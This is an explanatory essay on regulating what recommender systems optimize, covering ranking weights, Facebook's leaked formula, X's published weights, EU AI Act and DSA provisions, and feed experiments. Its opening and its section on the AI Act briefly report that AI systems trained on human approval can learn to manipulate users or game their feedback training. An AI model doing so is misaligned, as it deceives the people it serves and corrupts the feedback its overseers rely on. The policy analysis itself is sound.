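# Regulating optimization objectives directly, from recommender transparency to objective restrictions

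## What an optimization objective is and how a law can reach it

An optimization objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to maximize. Recommender systems, which select and order the posts in a social media feed or the videos on a streaming site, usually maximize some form of engagement, such as clicks, replies or watch time. AI assistants can acquire a similar objective when their developers train them on users' approval. Engagement is easy to count and it earns money. But a system can raise engagement by manipulating people, and it can learn to do this without any engineer choosing a manipulative technique.

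Most law on manipulation prohibits firms from doing certain things to people. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have recently begun to write rules about the objectives that systems optimize as well. Such rules must apply to something inside the system, which is easiest to find in the ranking of a feed.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced the process together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove prohibited material. A cheap model then cuts what is left to about 500 candidates, a more expensive one scores them, and a last pass rearranges the top of the list, for example so that one account does not fill it. The objective shows most plainly in the scoring. For each post the system predicts the probability that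 this user will take each of several actions, multiplies each probability by a number (the ranking weight) and adds the results:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Take two invented posts on a platform that counts only likes and replies.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with like weight 1, reply weight 10 | Score with both weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

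Post B outranks post A by 0.90 to 0.50 when a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but post A leads by 0.32 to 0.18 when the two count the same. The posts and the predictions about the user are identical in both cases. The order flips when the reply weight, w, passes about 3.3, because post B's score (0.10 + 0.08w) then exceeds post A's (0.30 + 0.02w). Whoever chose the weight of 10 may never have seen either post and may only have wanted to encourage conversation.

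Real formulas are longer. Some actions, such as asking to see fewer posts of a certain kind, have negative weights, and Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform ranks on engagement alone. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists other signals that can enter the score, such as a source's credibility or a playlist's diversity. The formula that Twitter released still has the same core. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes it as the first engagement formula from a major social media platform.

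Engagement in such a formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value of a post to the person reading it, which is harder to measure. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that engagement can be high when value is low, since people reply to posts that anger them and watch addictive videos out of temptation. A like is better evidence of value than a click. Engagement is still some evidence of value. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, treats it as a known correlate of retention (the share of users who come back after a set period) and allows that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare.

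The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) proposes checking a platform from outside by surveying its users. Under this test, the design is failing users' long-term preferences if meaningful numbers of them regret their time on the platform or report a loss of self-control. This seems sensible, since people do go back to things they regret.

A proxy gets worse once people learn what it rewards. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) sets out a model in which two producers compete for the top place in front of one user. For each kind of action, the platform's prediction about an item is a sum:

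y = v + b + ξ + e

Here v is the item's true value to the user on reflection, b is the user's bias towards that action, ξ is noise from limited data, and e is the producer's effort to manipulate the user into acting. The platform can use only their total. Suppose post A's author adds a taunt that raises P(reply) from 0.02 to 0.07 without affecting likes. With the reply weight at 10, A's score doubles to 1.00 and A overtakes B. With both weights at 1, the same taunt would have added only 0.05 to A's score. Nobody at the platform designed the taunt, but the weights chosen there determine how much it raises the score.

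### Training, weights and launch metrics

An objective can be part of a model's training, the weights the firm applies when the system runs, or the metric the firm uses to judge its product teams.

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error, or to raise a reward. In a feed, as Thorburn and colleagues explain, engineers train models to predict likes and replies accurately. A feed can therefore strongly favor engagement even if none of its models is trained to maximize it, because engineers can set the weights applied to those predictions to favor engagement. A chatbot has no list of posts to score. Its developers train it to produce answers that earn a high reward, often from a reward model (a second model that scores the answers), so training sets more of the objective than it does in a feed.

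The launch metric is the figure a company uses to decide whether a change goes out to everyone, usually measured in an A/B test that compares two versions on live users. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for European policymakers, product teams run thousands of experiments a year against metrics that the company has selected. Keeping the changes that raise the metric is also a form of optimization, even though people carry out part of it and the metric need not appear in the ranking code. The metric can also affect the ranking formula's weights, because on some platforms an algorithm picks them to maximize a single overriding figure, such as retention, that the formula itself does not contain.

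A rule on one of these can leave the others unchanged. If a legislature forbade firms from training ranking models to maximize engagement, the platform in the example would already comply, because it trains its models for accuracy. A cap of 1 on the reply weight would put the original post A back on top. But product teams would still get approval for changes that raised daily use, and after a few hundred experiments the platform might have a larger reply button, more notifications and a different way of choosing the 500 candidates. Conversely, a ban on judging teams by usage would leave last year's weights in the code. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore asks platforms to disclose their weights and, separately, the metrics they use to evaluate product teams.

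### Why a ban on techniques can miss the problem

The European Union already has two general bans on manipulation that are relevant to feeds and assistants. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits firms from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

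Although the AI Act's ban on manipulation uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extends it to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One of the Commission's examples is a model that games its training on human feedback through manipulative techniques. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

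An authority must also identify a technique, show that it is capable of distorting behaviour, and draw a plausible causal link from that distortion to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. The Commission also exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, provided that the firm has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely, and it leaves the ordinary pursuit of engagement alone. Its examples include two companion products that could be maximizing the same metric. The first, which is lawful, has a human-like manner that makes users more engaged without being likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The second, an example of psychological harm, makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour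 as a possible result.

This fits the taunting post awkwardly. Each reader loses a little time and gets a little annoyed, so any harm lies in the total across millions of readers. The Commission considers scale and cumulative effects when it assesses whether harm is significant, so a case is conceivable, but someone would have to show that the total harm is significant.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, targets dark patterns, interface designs that deceive users or steer them into choices they would not otherwise make. Intent is again unnecessary, because the law's preamble, as quoted by EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect". But the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, concerns how platforms "design, organise or operate their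 online interfaces". A lawyer could argue that ordering a feed is part of operating an interface, but a ranking weight is very different from a misleading button. The article also does not apply to practices covered by EU consumer law or data protection law, and those laws cover much of what a business does when it profiles consumers for profit. Leiser (2024) considers Article 25's capacity to regulate deceptive design limited. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* similarly finds the DSA and the AI Act less useful than consumer law against attention-capturing designs, which work partly through adaptive algorithms.

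Better drafting would not solve the underlying problem that a list of techniques stays fixed while the search for new ones continues. The Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* compares engagement to gravity. If one behaviour that wins reach is banned, users will find a way round the ban, as a river flows round a small dam, and the same pull acts on the people who build the platform. A firm that tests thousands of variants is searching in the same way, and it may never learn which human weakness the winning variant exploits. Technique rules do have one large advantage, because a court can recognize a fake countdown timer, while an objective is much harder to show to a judge.

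### What a law can demand instead

The mildest legal requirement is disclosure. Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), doubt that the wording is tight enough and argue that platforms should also disclose the key metrics they optimize for. They note that the German public broadcaster ZDF has published formal definitions of its metrics.

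A law can also leave the objective in place and require the firm to offer an alternative. Article 38 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of their recommender that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's behaviour. That version could still optimize for engagement by ranking posts by how much engagement they get from other users.

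Restricting the objective is more direct. The law forbids a firm to maximize a certain quantity or names another for it to pursue. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to optimize by default for long-term user value, even if short-term engagement falls. Such a law is hard to draft because the legislature must define the quantity and decide whether the rule applies to the training, the weights or the launch metric. If the law bans maximizing engagement but omits retention, the firm has a reason to maximize retention instead.

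Bans on particular features, such as endless scrolling or autoplay, are far easier to write and to check, since an inspector need only open the app. But like technique bans, they leave the firm free to look for a substitute. Liability for outcomes avoids this weakness because the firm pays for the harm, whatever mechanism produced it. However, someone must prove causation, usually after the harm has happened. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA take a related but preventive approach, requiring the largest platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from the design of their recommenders.

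### Observability and commercial pressure

One test of any such rule is observability, meaning whether a regulator can see what the system is trained or tuned to maximize. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that platforms hide nearly everything about their feeds except the final output, which depends heavily on the goals behind it. To describe five large platforms, she and her colleagues had to rely on patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts. Those goals are hard to infer from the output. An outsider who sees post B above post A can't tell that the reply weight is more than 3.3 times the like weight without knowing all four probabilities, which are on the platform's servers and differ from user to user. Launch metrics are probably even harder to detect from outside, since they leave no direct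 trace in the feed.

The other test is whether the rule still works when firms have commercial reasons to resist it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, the longer report behind its European guide, describes firms that reward product teams for short-term gains in usage and investors who reward firms for large audiences. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, a chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*. A firm that must offer such a feed therefore has a reason to make it hard to find, and Gahntz and Pershan warn that platforms have hidden such options before.

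The conflict is sometimes weaker. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a six-month ranking experiment in which lower polarization did not necessarily reduce engagement. This result is encouraging for rules against a side effect of ranking, but less so for a rule against maximizing engagement, which would require the firm to give up some of what it sells.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's own proposal is meant to meet both tests. Platforms would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish aggregate results comparing that group with everyone else, and have the experiment independently audited. A regulator would then have evidence from inside the firm about how its changes affect people. The institute expects firms to design for their users' interests because the results would otherwise show users growing less satisfied.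 That depends on firms wanting to avoid the embarrassment more than they want to keep the usage they would lose.

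## Facebook's and X's ranking formulas and the case for publishing them

In January 2018 Facebook overhauled its News Feed, changing its objective to favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family, though no law required it to. Outsiders can follow the results because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021.

### Facebook's change of metric

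Facebook had already shown it would accept lower usage. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that same month that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. That cut came before the MSI formula, so the figure does not include any usage lost because of the formula.

The company also surveyed over 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the results to adjust how much different relationships counted.

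But the formula still had to count actions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had been worth five likes each since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger emotional impression. These weights did not distinguish friendly comments from insulting ones.

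Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained about the overhaul in an email quoted in the internal documents (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At the leaked rates, 16,000 comments are worth at least as much as 240,000 likes, before any adjustment for who wrote them. The company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting attention.

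A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab also found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. A Facebook employee had warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post report quoted by beSpacific. This correlation does not show how much less of that material people would have seen under other weights, but it was a good reason to stop ranking posts higher for drawing anger.

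Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each, as Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* recounts. The cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, so Facebook had apparently been rewarding anger for years without needing to. Another possible explanation is that angry readers also write comments. If a comment still counted for many times as much as a like, the feed could have kept promoting many of the same posts.

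A law against maximizing time spent would have allowed all of this, since the new target was interaction. Without the leak, a regulator would have known the target's pleasant-sounding name but none of the point values.

### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released part of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code did not include the most important piece, the list of ranking weights. Engineers adjust the weights so often that Twitter stores them outside the code, so it had to publish them in a separate file.

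In *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, ernests reads the ranking weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, or 27 times as much. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with counted 75. PostEverywhere, a marketing company, lists −74 for negative feedback such as muting an author and −369 for a report.

The release showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that, according to recommender systems researcher Jonathan Stray, the US Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label those tweets as ads if the boost counts as paid promotion. But the multiplier is hard to interpret. Narayanan warns that doubling a tweet's score does not double its audience, which also depends on how users react and how the system responds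 to those reactions.

Twitter did not release the trained models that predict what each user will do, or the data behind them, because releasing either would violate users' privacy. This is a significant omission. Narayanan expects different algorithms trained on the same data to behave much more alike than the same algorithm trained on different data. Musk promised regular updates, but Social Media Today reports that they never came.

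### What X released in 2026

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, released its algorithm again in January and May 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and worried that it gave a false impression that someone could use it for auditing. The description released in May (X, 2026) gave the scoring formula, the same weighted sum as before, and listed 15 actions that the system predicts, but left out the values of the weights. The only trained model in the May release was a miniature version of Phoenix, the model that makes the predictions.

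Outsiders can learn a fair amount from code like this, such as which filters remove a post and which kinds of behavior the system tries to predict. The May list includes dwell, the time someone spends on a post, which is an implicit signal because the system infers a preference from behavior. Narayanan had been glad that the 2023 formula did not count pausing over a tweet while scrolling, because people pause over trashy content that they would never share. The May code was therefore a reason to suspect that X had begun rewarding such pauses, but it could not confirm this, because a term in a formula can have a weight of zero. For example, a later version of X's formula included a prediction of whether someone would finish a video, with a weight of zero.

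X published the weights on August 13, 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports a selection of them. The table compares some of these with the 2023 values and with those in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026) by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
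| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between users who follow each other |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. When the August list came out, people misread it to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. According to X, a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

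An outsider also can't use the weights alone to predict which of two posts will rank higher. In the previous section's invented example, post A is more likely to get a like and post B a reply. X's August weights value a reply at ten likes, the ratio used there, so B leads by 0.45 to 0.25. But if the user is half a percentage point more likely to tap "not interested" on B than on A, B's score falls by 0.216 relative to A's, and A ranks first. Only the trained model, given that user's history, can estimate that half-point difference.

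X has not published that model. The August release includes the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, along with synthetic data for experiments. In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people could run the ranker outside the company. But their version would lack what the ranker has learned from real users. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists Phoenix's live parameters among the omissions, along with the ad auction, the instructions for the AI system that labels posts, and several cutoffs that X replaced with a dummy value.

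The numbers also go out of date quickly. X changed the "not interested" weight four times between August and December. The penalty rose in absolute terms, which is how Mick reads it, but fell relative to the weight of a like, which also rose. One "not interested" offset 86.4 likes in August and 78.7 in December. A regulator who had only one of these lists, or only one row from each, could easily get the direction of the change wrong.

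The code X published may not be the code it runs. Musk said in July 2026 that X would invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Mick found that the public code omitted a switch that decides whether a new penalty applies in the final ranking, and he could only guess that it was on. Outsiders cannot confirm what runs without an inspection inside the company.

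### What an audit from outside found

Researchers can study a ranking formula's effects without seeing the formula. Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran such a study in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter released its weights, and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). They recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

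This design addresses a weakness in earlier work. If engaging tweets are angry, the algorithm may be to blame, or people may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparison with the chronological feed holds constant whom each person follows. Asking people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one also accounts for their preferences among an account's posts, since someone might follow an account and still prefer its angrier posts.

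The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents each rose by 0.24. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. They also reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier but less angry, on the theory that a platform testing for retention would learn to cheer people up. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

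These effects are fairly small, except for the one on anger, and people reported their feelings right after reading a tweet, so the feelings may not last. The audit also compares the whole ranking system with no ranking, so it doesn't show whether the large weight on replies caused the effects. I suspect the weight contributed, given what comments did on Facebook, but testing this would require an experiment that changes only that weight.

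Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by how much each person said they valued them. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers could choose only from the tweets they had already collected, so a real feed built this way might look quite different.

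A later study found a similar gap between ranking and values by surveying 715 X users on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and comparing their answers with the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The team has made a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by stated values, but Ziv Epstein, the first author, concedes that it too could end up echoing people's tastes.

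Audits like these need access to the platform's data. Milli and colleagues fetched the chronological tweets through Twitter's API, which lets outside programs request data. By the time Twitter published its code that spring, Narayanan was reporting that the company had essentially shut down even the minimal research the API had allowed, so outsiders had lost a way to measure the effects of the formula they could now read.

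### Long-term user value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (March 2025) proposes a different objective and a way to check on it. The objective is long-term user value, defined as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The word "deliberative" excludes reflexes, such as stopping to look at a car crash. Platforms can't use clicks to distinguish such reflexes from deliberative preferences, so the institute wants them to draw on other data, such as surveys and users' stated preferences.

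Besides ranking weights and team metrics, it asks platforms to disclose the input data their recommenders use. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New EU Guidelines Set to Strengthen Digital Safety for Children in Europe* repeats the request in comments on the EU's draft guidelines for protecting minors. Input data matters because even a formula with modest weights can draw on very intimate information about a person. A follow-up by the institute notes that companies often tie employees' performance targets closely to engagement, which is why the team metrics matter too.

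The most useful part of the proposal is probably the year-long experiments described earlier, which compare users exempted from design changes (a holdout group) with everyone else. An ordinary A/B test measures the effect of one change over a short time, while a holdout experiment measures the combined effect of hundreds of changes, including effects that develop slowly, such as users getting tired of the app. These experiments don't require the trained model, the ranking weights or any theory about which feature caused harm.

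However, a holdout only compares the current feed with last year's, so it can show that a platform is getting worse but not that it was already bad. People in the holdout group also read posts by authors trying to rank well under the new formula, so the two groups differ less than they would on separate platforms.

### Gaming, trade secrets and a vague target

Platforms can object that people will exploit published weights, and the objection has some merit. Days after X's August release, Social Media Today was advising brands that the best way to maximize reach was to get people to copy and share links. Mick's thread is largely a list of what to post and what to avoid.

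But secrecy did not protect Facebook. Peretti worked out what its formula rewarded by watching which posts did well, and any publisher with enough posts can do the same. Large media companies can do this kind of trial and error more easily than small ones, so publishing the formula may slightly reduce the large companies' advantage.

X has publicly described some of its measures against gaming. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. It also says that a report affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, which makes it harder for a group to coordinate reports in a chat. Narayanan thought platforms could detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, but he added that this is hard for a company that has fired so many engineers. A sensible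 rule could require firms to publish their ranking weights but let them withhold the thresholds of their spam filters.

The trade-secret objection looks weaker. Engagement ranking follows a well-known template, and X has released its version under a license that lets rivals use it. A rival that copied the weights would still lack X's users and the model trained on their behavior, which presumably hold most of the commercial value. X's willingness to publish doesn't prove that publishing is harmless for every company, but a firm that claims serious harm should now have to explain why its case is different.

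A harder problem is that long-term user value is vague. People have many aspirations, and some conflict. Someone may want to be well informed about politics and also to feel calm. A platform could design its surveys to get the answers that make it look best. It could also find that the posts people say they value are the ones that flatter their opinions, as the audit of Twitter suggests. A court would struggle to decide whether a company had optimized for long-term user value.

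This is a strong objection to a law that orders firms to maximize long-term user value, but a much weaker one to a duty to disclose. A regulator can check whether a company published its weights, or kept its holdout group intact for a year, without deciding what a good life online is. It could also set the survey questions in advance, so the company can't choose them after seeing the results.

### What it costs to rank less by engagement

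Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* says that in experiments, users of engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention and spend more time than users of chronological feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that chronological feeds can make the experience worse, and suggests ranking posts by other criteria, such as quality or "bridging", which favors posts that appeal to people on different sides.

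The losses seem much smaller when a platform keeps ranking but changes what it rewards, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of the angry reaction. Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, in which more diverse feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content while they continued to enjoy the platform. The feeds had only modest effects on users' own behavior, which is reassuring for a company worried about losing activity but a little disappointing for anyone who hoped a better feed would quickly change how people behave. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months, so it is weak evidence about a platform like Facebook over several years.

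The six-month ranking experiment described earlier, in which polarization fell without necessarily reducing engagement, has a different limitation. Its organizers could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, they predict larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would start writing for the new formula. The drawbacks could also grow, because creators who benefit from outrage might take their audiences to a competitor, an effect that a browser extension can't test.

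## The Digital Services Act's transparency duty and its feed without profiling

X chose to publish its ranking weights and could stop at any time. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a weaker kind of disclosure. It also requires the largest platforms to offer a second feed that doesn't use profiling, but neither requirement mentions engagement.

### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 applies to any online platform that uses a recommender system, including video sites and secondhand furniture marketplaces. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt, unless they run a very large platform. All other platforms must describe the recommender's main parameters in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language" (as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The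 description must include at least the most important criteria for determining what a user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must also let users switch between them at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the section where the ordering happens.

The law firm Freshfields summarizes the duty as disclosing the main parameters and the associated user settings. Article 27 doesn't mention ranking weights, so a platform can probably comply without publishing them. If so, X's August 2026 list goes well beyond what European law requires, and a similar law would not have forced Facebook to reveal in 2018 how many likes a comment counted for.

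Article 38, a single sentence, requires very large platforms and search engines to provide at least one option "for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling. One app may have separate recommenders for its home page, short videos and search results, and each needs such an option. When Anna Vicinanza wrote *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission had designated 22 platforms and two search engines as very large. The first of them had to comply from late August 2023.

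Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that could be up to $12 billion per violation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ireland Moves Deeper Into DSA Oversight With New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*. Only the Commission can fine a platform for breaching Article 38. It shares enforcement of Article 27 with the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is Ireland for Meta, Google, TikTok and X.

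### A parameter is not an objective

A video app could give its users this notice: "We look at how long you watch videos, which accounts you follow and how recent a video is. Watch time counts most, because it helps us find videos you will enjoy." The notice plausibly satisfies Article 27, because it lists the main criteria, ranks them and gives a reason. But users can't tell from it what the app optimizes for. It would be true of an app that maximizes watch time, and also of one that chooses its weights to raise users' satisfaction in surveys and uses watch time mainly to detect misleading titles, by demoting videos that people abandon after five seconds.

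The notice could also stay the same if the company changed its launch metric from, say, daily minutes to monthly retention. A launch metric isn't a criterion for suggesting any particular video, even though it influences which videos the system suggests to everyone.

Article 27 can be read more strictly. If a company gives watch time a large weight because experiments showed that this raised retention, then retention is the real reason for the weight, and the article requires companies to give their reasons. A regulator could insist on that answer under the existing text. But in *Ineffective by design* (2026), Matteo Fabbri, a researcher who follows the Act's enforcement, finds the duties on recommenders still largely vague and the Commission's guidance lacking.

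Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, found in late 2024 that Meta explained in some detail which signals influence its recommendations, while TikTok gave only a high-level overview. Both offered few controls. Reviglio and Fabbri think the platforms read Article 27 narrowly, as requiring them to make existing controls easy to reach but not to create new ones. The article's reference to "any options" that users have gives this reading some support.

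An accurate explanation can also be nearly useless. Vicinanza looked up why Instagram had shown her a fashion company's ad, which a neighboring article of the Act requires it to explain. The reasons included her interactions with ads about clothing and travel, but also pets, relationships and software. In Verfassungsblog, Gahntz and Pershan make a similar complaint about feeds, that users learn little about how a recommender works from "you liked similar content". They also cite research in which users preferred explanations that were visual and interactive, which terms and conditions rarely are.

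Reviglio and Fabbri describe a menu in the Chinese video app Douyin that lists the interests the app has inferred, such as food, and divides them into narrower ones, such as restaurants or traditional snacks. Users can remove an interest or set how much it should count. This gives them far more control than a hashtag filter, but only over topics. The company still decides whether to pick the snack video that people will value or the one they will watch longest.

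### A feed without profiling can still chase engagement

An engagement formula needs only a small change to work without profiling. In place of the probability that this user will take an action, the platform uses the share of all viewers who took it:

score = Σ wᵢ · (share of viewers who took actionᵢ)

Suppose the first section's invented example kept the same weights and objective, but its probabilities were averages over all viewers instead of predictions about one. Post B would still outscore post A by 0.90 to 0.50, and would now rank higher for everybody.

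*No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) quotes an August 2023 announcement in which TikTok said that users who turn off personalization would see popular videos from where they live and from around the world. Popular videos are those that engaged other people. This feed is probably less absorbing than a personalized one, but Article 38 doesn't prevent TikTok from making it as absorbing as it can.

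Pershan and McCrosky nevertheless find the option satisfactory on privacy, which is closer to what Article 38 was written for. A system with rich data can discriminate by a trait even when it has no data on that trait. In their example, an ad system has data only on the length of users' hair, learns that people with short hair click more, and so shows the ad mostly to men. TikTok's option appears to use only location and language, which are too coarse for such inferences to be a major worry.

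Article 38 gives users no right to a personal feed that doesn't compete for their attention, which limits how far it can weaken the engagement objective. A feed ranked by what each user says they value, like the one Milli and colleagues built from Twitter posts, depends on data about that user's preferences. It would probably count as profiling, so a platform could not use it to satisfy the article.

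The main platforms have implemented the option in quite different ways.

| Platform | What the option shows | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Popular videos; followed accounts appear newest first in their own feeds | A setting that turns off personalization |
| Instagram and Facebook | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | In the Netherlands, a lasting choice on the home and Reels pages since January 2026; before that, a less visible option that kept resetting |
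| YouTube | A blank home page, with recommendations only beside a video that is playing | Switching off the watch history in the account settings |
| X | Posts from followed accounts | A "Following" tab at the top of the home page |

X's Following tab is the easiest to find, but a feed of followed accounts need not be chronological. In late 2025 X began ranking this tab by default too, and kept newest-first order as an additional setting.

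### What happened when Meta turned ranking off

A chronological feed removes the ranking weights altogether, and Meta has a good idea of what it loses without them. In the autumn of 2020 it worked with academic researchers on an experiment, which Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* The experiment included 23,391 adult Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in the United States. A random part of each group got a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election, while the rest kept the ranked one.

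Participants were heavier users than most. On Facebook, those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced time on the platform by about a fifth. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, a reduction of about a ninth. Instagram users with the chronological feed moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube.

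On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the share of uvcivil posts, but it raised the share of political posts by about 15% and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, from a low base. These changes did not measurably affect how polarized people were or how much they knew about politics.

These results are old, and the period was unusual. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The experiment therefore tested a ranked feed that spread less of this news than usual. Three months is also a short time to change anyone's politics, especially when their friends still see ranked feeds and share posts from them.

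Later evidence from X complicates the finding on attitudes. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not shift back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped.

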